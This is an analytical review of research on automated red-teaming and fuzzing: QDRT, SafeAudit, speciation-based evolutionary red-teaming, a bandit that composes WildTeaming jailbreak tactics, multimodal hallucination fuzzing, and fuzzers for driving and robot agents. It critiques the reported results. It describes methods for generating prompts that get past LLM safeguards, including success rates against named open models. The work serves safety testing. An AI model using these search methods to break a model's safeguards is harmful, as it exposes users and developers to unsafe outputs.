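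Suppose a response is clearly unsafe ($u=0.95$) and the prompt's style is probably right (probability 0.8). If the category is also probably right (0.9), the reward is 0.68. If the category is almost certainly wrong (0.05), the reward falls to 0.04. Averaging the three factors, as Beutel and colleagues did with their two scores for unsafe content, would give 0.88 and 0.60, so the policy would gain much less reward by writing prompts that fit the requested cell.

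Wang and colleagues train four policies and divide the attack styles among them, since a style that works for one risk category often works for others. Each policy covers all 14 categories in its two or three styles. The styles are assigned at random at first, then reassigned every 400 steps. In each reassignment, the policies take turns, and each receives the unassigned style it already writes most often.

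The archive also serves as the replay buffer for GFlowNet training. QDRT stores up to a fixed number of prompts in each cell, replacing the lowest-scoring one when the cell is full. It trains each policy on prompts from the cells assigned to that policy. Successful prompts of a rare kind therefore stay available for training even if the policies find thousands of another kind.

However, the reward doesn't depend on what the archive already contains, so a policy can earn as much for repeating a prompt as for first producing it, as long as the prompt suits the requested cell. The rule for storing prompts also has no similarity check, so near-copies could fill a cell. QDRT therefore encourages variety between cells but relies mainly on the GFlowNet loss for variety within them.

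The scores also measure Llama Guard's confidence, although Wang and colleagues describe higher scores as more severe. One response with a score of 0.998 begins as an outline for a children's workshop on creativity and social media. The prompt may have influenced that score more than the response did.

### How much QDRT gained

The headline gains of 25.97% in QD-score and 27.63% in coverage match the average relative gains over the GFlowNet baseline on three targets, so coverage rose by about 21 percentage points, not 27.63. The table gives each method's QD-score, out of a possible 154, with its coverage in brackets. Results for the four search and reinforcement learning methods are averages over five runs.

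| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Fine-tuned to write for a named cell, no reinforcement learning | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNet | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| QDRT | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

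Nearly all of QDRT's gain over the GFlowNet comes from filling more cells. The average score per filled cell on the three targets is 0.69, 0.62 and 0.86 for QDRT, and 0.70, 0.67 and 0.82 for the GFlowNet. Filling more cells is still an achievement, since the extra ones are probably harder to fill.

Much of the coverage also comes from naming the cell in the instructions. A policy fine-tuned with such instructions, without any reinforcement learning, covered slightly more cells than the GFlowNet on every target. The full method added 15 to 21 percentage points of coverage and raised the QD-score by 29% to 60%. These figures are a better guide to what reinforcement learning contributed than the headline gains, because the GFlowNet baseline had no information about the grid on which Wang and colleagues scored it.

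The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less fair because that search started from raw benchmark prompts, while the policies first learned from a set that another attack method had improved. Rainbow Teaming covered 40% to 66% of the cells here, but filled all 100 in the original work. There, the search chose the cells, whereas here a classifier sorted the finished prompts. The change in sorting may explain only part of the drop, because the grids and targets also differed.

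Coverage in this experiment includes cells whose best test scored close to zero. Against Gemma-2-9B, the raw benchmark prompts covered 12% of the grid, or about 18 cells, with an average score of 0.12. Coverage would be more informative if it counted only cells with a confirmed failure.

### Misplaced tests

A classifier's mistakes can make a repetitive policy look varied. Suppose a policy writes 200 tests of one kind on a 20-cell grid, and the classifier places 5% of them in other cells at random. Those 10 misplaced tests would fill about 8 of the other 19 cells. With the correct cell included, coverage would be about 45%, even though the policy found only one kind of failure.

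The replacement rule makes these mistakes hard to undo. A misplaced test with a score of 0.9 stays in its cell until another test scores higher, so a failure that belongs there but scores 0.6 would never enter the archive. If the policy learns from the same classifier, it may also find prompts that the classifier tends to misplace.

Wang and colleagues checked for this by having another language model relabel the styles of the finished prompts. QDRT's QD-scores fell by 2% to 10% but were still 25% to 34% higher than the GFlowNet's, so its lead probably doesn't come from one style judge's errors. Because the check used the same 11 styles and Llama Guard scores, it doesn't show how QDRT would do with a different grid or safety judge. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of other grids to future work.

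The choice of grid affects coverage even if every label is correct. With the same tests, merging similar styles would raise coverage for a search that had found only some of them, and splitting a style in two would lower it.

Failures outside the grid are harder to notice. QDRT puts every test in the cell for its most probable category and style, even if the test fits none of them well. A higher-scoring test in that cell may then displace an unfamiliar failure. If Llama Guard classifies the response as safe because the harm isn't on its list, the reward is close to zero and the policy learns to avoid that kind of test. Coverage can reach 98% no matter how many of these failures the archive misses.

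### Auditing an agent's safety tests

Existing safety benchmarks also have gaps. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, look for them in three benchmarks for agents that use tools such as email and travel booking. Their method, SafeAudit, counts a failure as new if written rules that prevent the benchmark's failures don't also prevent it. This is similar to patching the target, but with rules instead of fine-tuning.

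A language model first turns each benchmark failure into a rule about what the agent must or must not do. Chen and colleagues reduce these to between 7 and 20 rules per environment that still prevent all the benchmark's failures. Another model then writes 500 new tests for each environment. It starts from sequences of tool calls and identifies where each could go wrong, such as a contact search that returns two people with similar names. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, and the uncovered rate is the share of the 500 tests that are still unsafe after the last rule is added.

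Across 12 environments and three agent models, the uncovered rate averages 31% but ranges from 5.6% to 78%. It is below 20% in 17 of the 36 combinations, including all those with the AgentHarm benchmark, so the paper's claim of "more than 20%" holds only on average. A generator that worked from eight fixed risk categories averaged 22% and found fewer uncovered failures than SafeAudit in 31 of the 36 combinations, which suggests that a list of harms is a poor guide to how tool calls go wrong.

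In one failure, the agent replied to the right email thread but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious thread. In a grid of harm categories, this would probably fall under financial harm, along with simple scams that need a completely different fix.

An uncovered rate of 31% is a share of the tests that SafeAudit generated, not of all possible failures, and the generator was told to discard patterns that simple rules would block. The rate also depends on how well the agent follows the rules. In the email environment, it was 56.4% with GPT-4o mini and 9.8% with GPT-5. If a weak model breaks a rule that plainly applies, SafeAudit counts the test as uncovered even though the benchmark had covered it.

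Chen and colleagues also classify the remaining failures with something close to a grid, using five ways a fault can arise, such as ambiguity or outdated information, and four points at which it can occur, which gives 20 combinations. A third label, with no fixed list, describes what separates the right action from the wrong one, so a failure can count as new even if its combination of the first two labels already appears in the benchmark. By this standard, more than half of the uncovered failures were new in most environments. With an open label like this, an archive could expand to include new kinds of failure as they appear, though a language model then has to match labels that mean the same thing.

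As the number of tests grew, the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. This could mean that the generator had stopped producing new kinds of tests, rather than that the agent had few failures left. Estimating how many failures remain unseen requires a separate statistical method. Chen and colleagues do not claim to have found every failure.

### Dropping the grid

A search can group similar prompts into "species" as it finds them, instead of using cells defined in advance. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) shows that the resulting species depend heavily on the similarity measure and the grouping method.

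They sorted the same 3,139 prompts in several ways, using two measures of similarity. One was the distance between embeddings, and the other was a model's prediction of whether two prompts logically imply each other. A grouping method called DBSCAN then put prompts in the same species if a chain of close neighbours linked them, even when the prompts at the two ends were quite different.

With embeddings, this produced 167 species, with only 1.7% of their members off-topic. With the implication model and a stricter setting for how many neighbours a prompt needed, it produced 10 species, and 80.6% of their members were off-topic, nearly all of them in one huge species. A reward for finding new species would therefore count many of the same prompts as new under the first method and redundant under the second.

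Shelar and Desell also ran ten full searches per method, each with 2,000 tests. Fitness was a moderation classifier's score for the target's response, lowered slightly for refusals.

| Similarity and grouping | Median number of species | Median fitness of the top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, DBSCAN | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, DBSCAN | 2 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, grouped around a leading prompt | 89 | 0.69 |
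| Implication, grouped around a leading prompt | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| No species | – | 0.60 |

A search with two species did as well on this measure as one with 55, and the search with the most species wasn't the best. DBSCAN's apparent advantage over grouping around a leading prompt may be due to chance, because the 95% intervals for the difference include zero with both similarity measures. The top prompts became more alike over time under every method, so grouping alone didn't prevent this.

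The two DBSCAN searches differed more in the topics their high-scoring prompts covered. With embeddings, the best prompts of 21 species scored at least 0.9 and covered 20 topics. With implication, 70 prompts outside any species scored that high, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from a single starting prompt. Shelar and Desell could not have found this concentration from the number of species and the fitness scores. They had to label the prompts by the topics of the 50 starting prompts, which meant using a fixed list of categories again.

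## Learned against random combination of test ingredients

WildTeaming, a red-teaming system from 2024, builds each test by combining ingredients at random. This is usually a stronger baseline than the untrained generators used in most language-model experiments so far. Researchers at the bank Capital One kept its ingredients but replaced the random draw with a small learned selector. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods over 10,000 tests each, with the same model writing the attacks for both.

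### What WildTeaming leaves to chance

WildTeaming builds its tests from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics collected from the internet. For each test, it draws a request and one or more tactics at random and inserts them into fixed instructions for an attacker model, which writes the prompt. With one tactic per test there are about 672 million combinations, so 10,000 tests can cover at most about one in 67,000. With two tactics there are more than 8 trillion combinations.

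Random draws spread the tests widely but make no use of earlier results. Even if requests on one theme keep succeeding, WildTeaming is no more likely to return to it. Counting successes for each combination, as Zhang and colleagues did for their 12 risk categories, wouldn't help because the search would try almost every combination at most once. The selector has to learn from the results of similar combinations instead.

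### How the bandit chooses

In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A contextual bandit also receives a description of each option, so a result for one option can change its estimates for similar ones. In Adaptive Instruction Composition (AIC), only this selector learns, and the attacker model, Mixtral-8x7B, stays fixed. Each trial has five steps:

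1. Draw 500 candidate combinations at random.
2. Turn each request and each tactic into an embedding and compress it to 10 numbers, so that a request with one tactic becomes 20 numbers.
3. Score the candidates with a small neural network and pick the one with the highest score.
4. Have the attacker write a prompt from it, send the prompt to the target, and ask the judge (Llama Guard 2) whether the response is a violation. The reward is 1 or 0.
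5. Update the network using all the results so far.

The network has one hidden layer of 100 units. It has $(20+1)\times 100+(100+1)=2{,}201$ weights, including the constant added at each unit, whereas a red-team policy can have billions.

In step 3, the bandit draws each candidate's score from a normal distribution. The mean $\mu$ is the network's estimate of the chance of success, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how uncertain that estimate is. This is Thompson sampling again, with a normal distribution in place of the Beta distribution in Zhang and colleagues' loop.

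Suppose a familiar candidate has an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The unfamiliar candidate gets the higher score about 26% of the time. If tests of similar candidates leave its estimate at 0.3 but reduce its standard deviation to 0.1, that share falls to about 4%. The bandit therefore explores candidates with uncertain estimates and gradually stops trying kinds that don't work.

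A setting called $\lambda$ controls how quickly the uncertainty disappears. The variance of a candidate's score is

$$\sigma^2=\lambda\sum_j\frac{g_j^2}{U_j},$$

where $g_j$ is how strongly weight $j$ affects the candidate's estimate. $U_j$ starts at $\lambda$ and grows by $g_j^2$ each time the bandit selects a candidate. For a single weight with $g=1$ throughout, the variance after $n$ trials is $\lambda/(\lambda+n)$. It starts at 1 whatever the value of $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, one trial reduces it to about 0.01, while with $\lambda=1$ that takes 100 trials.

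Zymet and colleagues compare an exploratory setting they call "subtle" ($\lambda=1$) with an exploitative one they call "aggressive" ($\lambda=0.1$ for Mistral-7B and 0.01 for two larger Llama models). Exploration is stronger with many candidates than in the two-candidate example. Among 500 candidates with a standard deviation of 0.3, the luckiest draw will typically be about 0.9 above its estimate, which would outweigh most real differences in success rate.

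AIC also blocks any combination that has succeeded from being used again. This rule resembles a redundancy penalty but hardly ever has any effect. Over a whole run, the bandit is given 5 million candidates, less than 1% of the one-tactic combinations, so a given combination is unlikely to come up twice. Even with 4,500 successes, I expect fewer than 20 candidates to be blocked. The rule also doesn't limit how often the bandit can pair the same request with other tactics. Any variety must come mainly from the random candidates and the exploration setting.

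### Which setting found more kinds of failure

The table gives results for one tactic per test. The last two columns give the average cosine similarity among the successful requests and among the attacks written from them, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| Target | Search | Success | Distinct successful requests | Request similarity | Attack similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Random | 25.2% | 2,408 | 0.168 | 0.271 |
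| | Exploratory | 36.3% | 3,021 | 0.152 | 0.270 |
| | Exploitative | 56.7% | 2,613 | 0.237 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3-70B | Random | 8.8% | 864 | 0.146 | 0.262 |
| | Exploratory | 15.5% | 1,321 | 0.152 | 0.265 |
| | Exploitative | 45.0% | 1,052 | 0.240 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Random | 18.3% | 1,763 | 0.164 | 0.266 |
| | Exploratory | 24.7% | 2,240 | 0.155 | 0.269 |
| | Exploitative | 55.8% | 1,900 | 0.240 | 0.353 |

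The exploratory setting found 25% to 53% more distinct successful requests than random combination, and they were about as varied. The exploitative setting mainly raised the success rate, to between 2.2 and 5.1 times the random rate. It found only 8% to 22% more distinct successful requests, and both the requests and the attacks were more alike.

At its observed rates, random combination would need roughly 13,000 to 15,000 trials to match the exploratory setting's count of distinct requests, and 11,000 to 12,000 to match the exploitative setting's. It would need about 22,000 to 51,000 trials to match the exploitative setting's total successes. The bandit is therefore much more useful to a developer who wants many examples for safety training than to one who wants to know which requests get through.

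Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the system more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate and found a wider range of successful requests. The success rate more than doubled only in the exploitative setting, and most of the extra range came from the exploratory setting.

The exploitative bandit's successful requests also became less varied as it learned. Against Mistral-7B, the average similarity between them rose from 0.147 among the first 500 successes to 0.332 by the end of the run. Under the exploratory setting, it stayed between 0.148 and 0.159. Against Llama-3-70B, each block of 300 exploitative successes contained about 230 to 250 distinct requests, but the whole run of 4,500 contained only 1,052, so the later blocks must have mostly repeated requests that had already worked.

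Adding ingredients changed this trade-off. With three tactics per test and $\lambda=0.01$, the bandit succeeded 54.1% of the time against Mistral-7B and 37.1% against Llama-3.3-70B, roughly twice the random rates. It also found 53% and 59% more distinct requests than random combination, a larger gain than in the exploratory setting with one tactic. Its requests were still somewhat more alike, with similarities of 0.219 and 0.170, compared with 0.167 and 0.159 for random combination. Zymet and colleagues suggest that the extra tactics act as a control on diversity. This may be because the request then makes up only a quarter of the network's input, so the bandit has more to choose between besides the request.

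None of these results has a repeat run or a confidence interval. With 10,000 trials, sampling error in the success rates is at most about one percentage point, but chance results early in training can also affect a learner's final performance. The gains in success rate are probably too large for this to matter much, but the smaller differences in the number of distinct requests are less certain.

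### What the bandit learned

The exploitative bandit seems to have learned mainly which requests to use. Its 4,500 successes against Llama-3-70B included 1,052 distinct requests and 2,933 distinct tactics, whereas the same number of random draws would have included about 4,300 and 3,800. The choice of request therefore narrowed far more than the choice of tactic. Zymet and colleagues similarly conclude that the targets' defences depend more on the kind of request than on the kind of tactic.

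(Their count of tactics for random combination against this target is probably a mistake. It gives 876 distinct tactics for 876 successes, but that many random draws from 13,311 would normally include about 28 repeats.)

This suggests a simpler baseline that the experiments don't include. A search could keep a list of successful requests and, half the time, pair one of them with a random new tactic. It would need no embeddings or neural network, and it might recover a good part of the exploitative setting's gain. The results show that using past successes beats ignoring them, but without this comparison it is unclear how much the bandit itself is needed.

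In an ablation on Mistral-7B, Zymet and colleagues replaced the embeddings with ones from BERT, an older model whose training doesn't place texts of similar meaning close together. The bandit learned more slowly and reached a lower success rate, so generalising between related ingredients seems to matter. Compressing each embedding to 10 numbers rather than 50 also sped up learning.

Other choices made little difference. Offering 1,000 or 1,500 candidates instead of 500 brought no measurable gain, and neither did adding a second hidden layer. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of drawing at random, reached a final success rate of about 75%, compared with 75% to 78% for Thompson sampling tuned for exploitation. How much the bandit explores therefore seems to matter more than the method it uses.

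The reward doesn't measure severity. One of the three successes that Zymet and colleagues print is advice that exercise can replace therapy, which receives the same reward as instructions for a serious crime. Even under the exploratory setting, the mental health and medical misinformation clusters accounted for 38% of the successful requests against Llama-3-70B, and the exploitative setting concentrated further on health.

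That may be a real weakness of the target, or the judge may flag health advice too readily, as a related judge did with the tetanus question in Yun and colleagues' experiments. Unlike random combination, a selector trained on the judge's verdicts will favour themes where the judge is too strict. Some of the measured gain could therefore be false positives. Having people check a sample of successes from each setting would show how much.

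The baseline is also slightly weaker than the original WildTeaming. Neither search uses WildTeaming's filter for low-risk prompts, because it depends on an in-house classifier. The filter would probably help random combination more than the bandit, which already learns to avoid requests that the judge rates as harmless.

### Transfer to another target

Zymet and colleagues also trained each bandit for 10,000 trials against one target and then used it for 5,000 trials against another without further training. Bandits trained on Mistral-7B succeeded against Llama-3-70B 18.4% of the time in the exploratory setting and 25.4% in the exploitative one, compared with 8.8% for random combination. For bandits trained on Llama-3-70B and used against Mistral-7B, the rates were 31.2% and 55.5%, compared with 25.2% for random combination.

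The transferred bandits reportedly achieved between 56% and 119% of the success rate of bandits trained directly on the target. Figures above 100% probably arise because a directly trained bandit's average includes its early trials, before it had learned anything, whereas a transferred bandit has already finished learning. Comparing transferred bandits with the later trials of directly trained ones would be fairer and would give lower percentages.

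The results show that what the bandit learned is useful beyond one model. It is less clear whether the two targets share weaknesses, because the attacker model and the judge stayed the same throughout. A bandit that had learned which requests Mixtral turns into good attacks, or which topics Llama Guard tends to flag, would also transfer well.

Transfer could be most useful for well-defended targets. Zymet and colleagues argue that random combination would rarely succeed against such a model, while an adaptive search could exploit the few weaknesses it finds. In their results, the largest relative gain is indeed against Llama-3-70B, where random combination does worst. But a bandit learns from successes, and if only one random trial in 1,000 succeeded, it would see about ten successes in 10,000 trials. Training it first on an easier target might avoid this problem. All three targets are open-weight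 models from 2023 and 2024, so the argument is untested on the strongest current systems.

### HarmBench and the cost of a run

The paper reports its strongest results on HarmBench, where an exploitative bandit found a working attack for all 400 harmful behaviours against Mistral-7B and for 93.4% of them against Llama-3-70B. The next best method, AutoDAN-Turbo, reached 97.6% and 67.2%, and Rainbow Teaming reached 24.4% against the Llama model.

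These figures are weak evidence on whether learned selection beats random selection. The bandit had up to 150 attempts at each behaviour and needed only one success. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 150 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. HarmBench also fixes the request, so the bandit could choose only the tactic, which seems to be the less important part of what it learns. The results don't include the obvious comparison, random combination with the same 150 attempts.

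The comparison with other methods is also uneven. The bandit had already trained for 10,000 trials on each target, though not on HarmBench's behaviours, and the other methods' scores come from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper instead of new runs. HarmBench's own classifier served as a second judge of the responses, but nobody used it to recheck the successes from the main experiment.

The main comparison accounts for compute better because the bandit learns during the 10,000 trials, so its training counts against its budget. Each simulation took 70 to 120 GPU hours, about as long as one with random combination, and nearly all of that time went to running the attacker, target and judge. The budget excludes the runs used to choose $\lambda$. Zymet and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 for Mistral-7B after seeing how often the bandit repeated requests at the lower value, and a team with a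 new target might need a few runs of its own to find a good balance.

### A bandit that alters images and questions

A bandit can also choose how to alter an existing test, as CLUTCH did when it chose where to mutate a program. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* uses this approach to test models that answer questions about images. It starts from 2,170 image-question pairs and looks for alterations that make the model's answers unfaithful to the image or to known facts.

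The bandit chooses among combinations of up to five alterations to the text and up to five to the image, at varying strengths. For each type of question, the fuzzer generates 1,024 combinations and tries each once on four examples. It then takes 16 guided steps, using either UCB or a rule that usually picks the combination with the best average so far. Finally, it tests the top three combinations on all the training examples and keeps the best.

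With these default settings, more than 98% of the bandit's trials happen before it starts choosing. Four examples per combination are also too few to identify a good one. If every combination caused a hallucination half the time and each answer scored 1 or 0, about 64 of the 1,024 would score four out of four by luck, and 16 steps couldn't retest them all. The method is closer to random search followed by a final selection than to a bandit that learns during the search.

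That makes it more important that the paper doesn't report a test against randomly chosen combinations of alterations. It compares the bandit with the original questions, with a "dynamic" setting that mutates them without the adaptive search, and with hill-climbing, which makes small changes to one combination and keeps those that help. The table shows the share of responses counted as hallucinations.

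| Model | Original questions | Dynamic | Hill-climbing | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7% | 39.8% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7% | 34.3% | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.0% | – | 48.9% | 51.3% |

I left out the dynamic result for Gemini 3 Flash because its row is identical to the bandit's row for Qwen3-VL-8B, which must be a copying error.

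The bandit beat hill-climbing by 0.7 to 3.3 points, but it also ran more tests. For a question type with 40 training examples, the default settings would give the bandit about 4,300 model evaluations and hill-climbing at most 750. The paper still reports that the bandit trained 16.8 times faster, but the bandit ran on eight GPUs and hill-climbing on one. Measured in total GPU time, the bandit was about 2.1 times faster.

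Hallucination rates also fell sharply on some types of question, which the overall rates don't show. For GPT-5.2, the bandit's alterations raised hallucinations about objects from 23% to 59%, but on questions that the model should decline to answer, the rate dropped from 86% to 23%. A search that picks the most harmful combination for each type of question should have left those questions unaltered, since making no alterations was a permitted option. The scores from four examples may have been too noisy to identify the best option, or the search may have used a different hallucination score from the one in the table.

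The reward has no novelty term or redundancy penalty. The fuzzer ends up with one combination of alterations for each type of question, and most of the variety in its tests comes from the original images and questions.

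## Fuzzers against random testing in driving and robot control

Researchers also fuzz trained agents, such as programs that steer a simulated car or keep a robot upright. A test is usually a starting situation, such as the shape of the ground or the positions of other cars. The fuzzer chooses the situation, and the agent then acts until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Random testing draws these situations at random, much as WildTeaming draws the ingredients of a prompt.

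Papers often call this work "RL fuzzing" because many of the agents under test were trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the fuzzers themselves choose situations by fixed rules or with the help of models trained by other means, so comparing them with random testing measures the benefit of guidance, which may differ from the benefit of a trained policy. A smaller group of researchers trains the tester with reinforcement learning.

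### Three agents and a second opinion

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on three agents trained by reinforcement learning.

| | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Get a weak car out of a valley | Walk on two legs over rough ground | Drive through simulated traffic |
| Numbers the fuzzer can change | 1 | 15 | 63 |
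| What counts as a crash | Not reaching the top in 200 steps | Falling within 300 steps | Colliding, or not arriving within 200 steps |
| Failure rate under random testing | 1.1% | 1.6% | 7.2% |

They chose agents that seldom fail and estimated each agent's failure rate from 1,000 random situations. Every method had 12 hours per agent, with five runs. As in program fuzzing, the results don't measure how severe a failure is. In CARLA, for example, a late arrival counts the same as a collision.

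Some situations are impossible for any agent. For example, if a pedestrian walks into a car that has already stopped, the collision doesn't show how well the agent drives. Kang and colleagues therefore had a second, independently trained agent attempt the situations in which the first had failed, and counted a crash only if the second agent succeeded. Under random testing, the second agents failed 0%, 0% and 2.5% of the time on the three tasks.

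This check discards any weakness that both agents share, even if a better driver would have coped. It may also count bad luck as a weakness. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, point out that CARLA's traffic is partly random and testers can't fully control it, so the second agent might succeed because another car happened to turn the other way.

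### How the fuzzers choose situations

MDPFuzz (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) keeps a pool of starting situations and mutates them. It measures each situation's sensitivity, which is how much the agent's total reward changes after a small random nudge to the situation. It then picks situations in proportion to their sensitivity, so three with sensitivities of 30, 15 and 5 are picked 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A mutant that doesn't cause a crash still enters the pool if the agent earned less reward on it than on the original, because a lower reward is a rough sign that the agent is closer to failing.

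A mutant also enters the pool if it leads to an unfamiliar run. For a run through the states $s_0,\dots,s_{M-1}$, MDPFuzz computes

$$d=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)},$$

where $p$ is a probability density estimated from earlier runs by adding up several bell-shaped curves (a Gaussian mixture model). A low $d$ means that the fuzzer has seen few runs like this one. Pang and colleagues call this coverage, though it is really a novelty score for a single test.

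To save time on repeated tests, SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if its states are too similar to those of earlier runs. A pretrained model estimates how much they differ at checkpoints during the run. This works like a redundancy penalty, except that it cuts a repeated test's remaining simulation time instead of reducing its reward.

CureFuzz, described in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), measures novelty with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict its output on the states that tests have reached. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar states and shrinks as similar ones recur, so CureFuzz, unlike curiosity-driven red-teaming, doesn't need to compare each test with a stored history. It then weighs novelty against the chance of a crash and favours situations in which the agent earned little reward. The curiosity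 signal comes from reinforcement learning, but CureFuzz uses it to choose seeds, not to train a policy.

The comparison also includes QDFuzz and G-Model. QDFuzz uses a quality-diversity search like those that build the archives in red-teaming. G-Model generates situations with a diffusion model, the kind many image generators use. G-Model comes closest to a fuzzer trained by reinforcement learning, because its developers fine-tuned the diffusion model with a reward for reaching new final states.

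### Crashes and simulation time

The table gives the average number of distinct crashes in 12 hours and the number of tests behind them.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 of 626,885 | 8,026 of 444,764 | 157 of 2,377 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 of 446,376 | 11,945 of 359,301 | 291 of 1,909 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 of 453,012 | 7,330 of 131,919 | 195 of 2,175 |
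| G-Model | 1,210 of 247,001 | 1,050 of 100,906 | 188 of 2,380 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 of 86,480 | 1,000 of 87,379 | 140 of 2,217 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 of 86,868 | 97 of 7,413 | 77 of 2,067 |

Random testing beat four of the five fuzzers on MountainCar and BipedalWalker, but only two on CARLA. Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance becomes important as tasks get more complex, because random search works poorly in a large search space.

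Simulation time probably explains much of this. A random test of the walking robot takes about a tenth of a second, so even a short time spent choosing each test greatly reduces how many a fuzzer can run. QDFuzz caused a crash in 5.6% of its tests on BipedalWalker, three times the random rate, but found fewer crashes in total because it ran less than a third as many tests. In CARLA, a test takes about 18 seconds whichever method chose it, and all six methods ran roughly 2,000 tests.

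MDPFuzz has the highest average on all three tasks, and Kang and colleagues report that its overall lead is statistically significant. On individual tasks, only its 49% lead over random testing on BipedalWalker looks reliable. On MountainCar the lead is 2%, about the size of the variation between runs. On CARLA, MDPFuzz's standard deviation was 55% of its average, so one or two good runs could account for much of the difference. G-Model's lead over random testing on CARLA is smaller, at 20%, but its results varied far less.

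On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every run, the same as the number of starting situations Kang and colleagues had supplied. They explain that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard situations aggressively and ran out of them within eight hours on this task. CureFuzz may drop a situation once it has produced a crash, which would limit it to 1,000 crashes. Its low total would then reflect that limit more than poor searching.

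Results were similar under other measures of efficiency. MDPFuzz also led when Kang and colleagues gave credit for finding crashes early. When only mutations are counted, MDPFuzz, QDFuzz and SeqDivFuzz needed about one per crash on MountainCar, while G-Model needed nearly 1,000 iterations.

### The most crashes and the most varied crashes

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as distinct if either the starting situation or the agent's path differs. A small mutation of a known crash usually counts as distinct, so the totals include many near-repeats. To measure variety, they grouped the crashes into clusters, once by starting situation and once by the agent's behaviour.

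| Method | BipedalWalker: situations / behaviour | CARLA: situations / behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 / 15.8 | 2.0 / 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 / 13.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 / 16.4 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 / 2.0 | 12.0 / 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 8.4 |

Two clusters is probably the lowest possible score, because the clustering method can't evaluate a single cluster. On MountainCar every testing method scored 2.0 for behaviour, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

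On CARLA, MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many crashes as random testing, but they fell into only two clusters of behaviour, against 6.2 for random testing. On BipedalWalker, random testing was about as varied as the best fuzzer. MDPFuzz's lack of variety on CARLA resembles that of red-team policies trained on success alone, although MDPFuzz has no policy that could narrow. It returns to situations where small changes have large effects, and the mutants that enter its pool are mostly slight variations on earlier ones.

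According to the abstract, SeqDivFuzz finds diverse crash behaviours. The text gives it a behaviour diversity score of 8.0 on BipedalWalker, but the results table lists that figure as the diversity of starting situations and shows the minimum score for behaviour. Different starting situations can evidently lead to the same kind of fall. SeqDivFuzz did better on CARLA, but it found only 77 crashes per run, and its results varied widely between runs.

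Kang and colleagues also report that the crash-inducing situations found by the different methods hardly overlap, and they recommend combining fuzzers. The advice is sensible because the methods' behaviour scores differ so much. But the low overlap is weak evidence for it if only exact matches were counted, because two searches over 15 continuous numbers would almost never produce the same situation, even if they found the same weakness.

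Kang and colleagues also tested whether varied crashes are more useful for repairing an agent. They fine-tuned the walking agent on each method's crashes, then fuzzed each tuned agent with all six methods. Only the agent tuned on SeqDivFuzz's crashes crashed less under every method, by 2% to 80%, even though SeqDivFuzz had found by far the fewest crashes. However, it still failed in 1.6% of the 1,000 random situations, the same rate as before tuning. The agent tuned on MDPFuzz's crashes failed in 1.3%, only three fewer situations. These results don't settle whether a varied set of crashes makes a better training set.

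### What MDPFuzz's coverage guidance added

Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more failures with its novelty score than without it. Mazouni and colleagues first tried to reproduce this result with the original code on the original four tasks.

They found several bugs. In one task, the program stored a reference to each starting situation instead of a copy. The situation changed as the test ran, so the pool filled with the final states of earlier runs, some of which had already failed. Results with this bug resembled the published ones, which suggests that it was present in the original evaluation. With the bugs fixed, the version without the novelty score found more failures in three of the four tasks, all except CARLA.

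Speed could explain that result, because computing the novelty score takes time and the test budget was set in hours. So Mazouni and colleagues also rewrote the fuzzers from scratch and gave each method 5,000 tests on seven tasks. The version without the novelty score found at least as many failures on every task, with 33% more on CARLA and 175% more on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. So the score didn't help even when its computing time didn't count against it. It also more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA.

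Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. The useful guidance seems to come from the simple parts of MDPFuzz, which mutate sensitive situations and keep mutants that lower the agent's reward.

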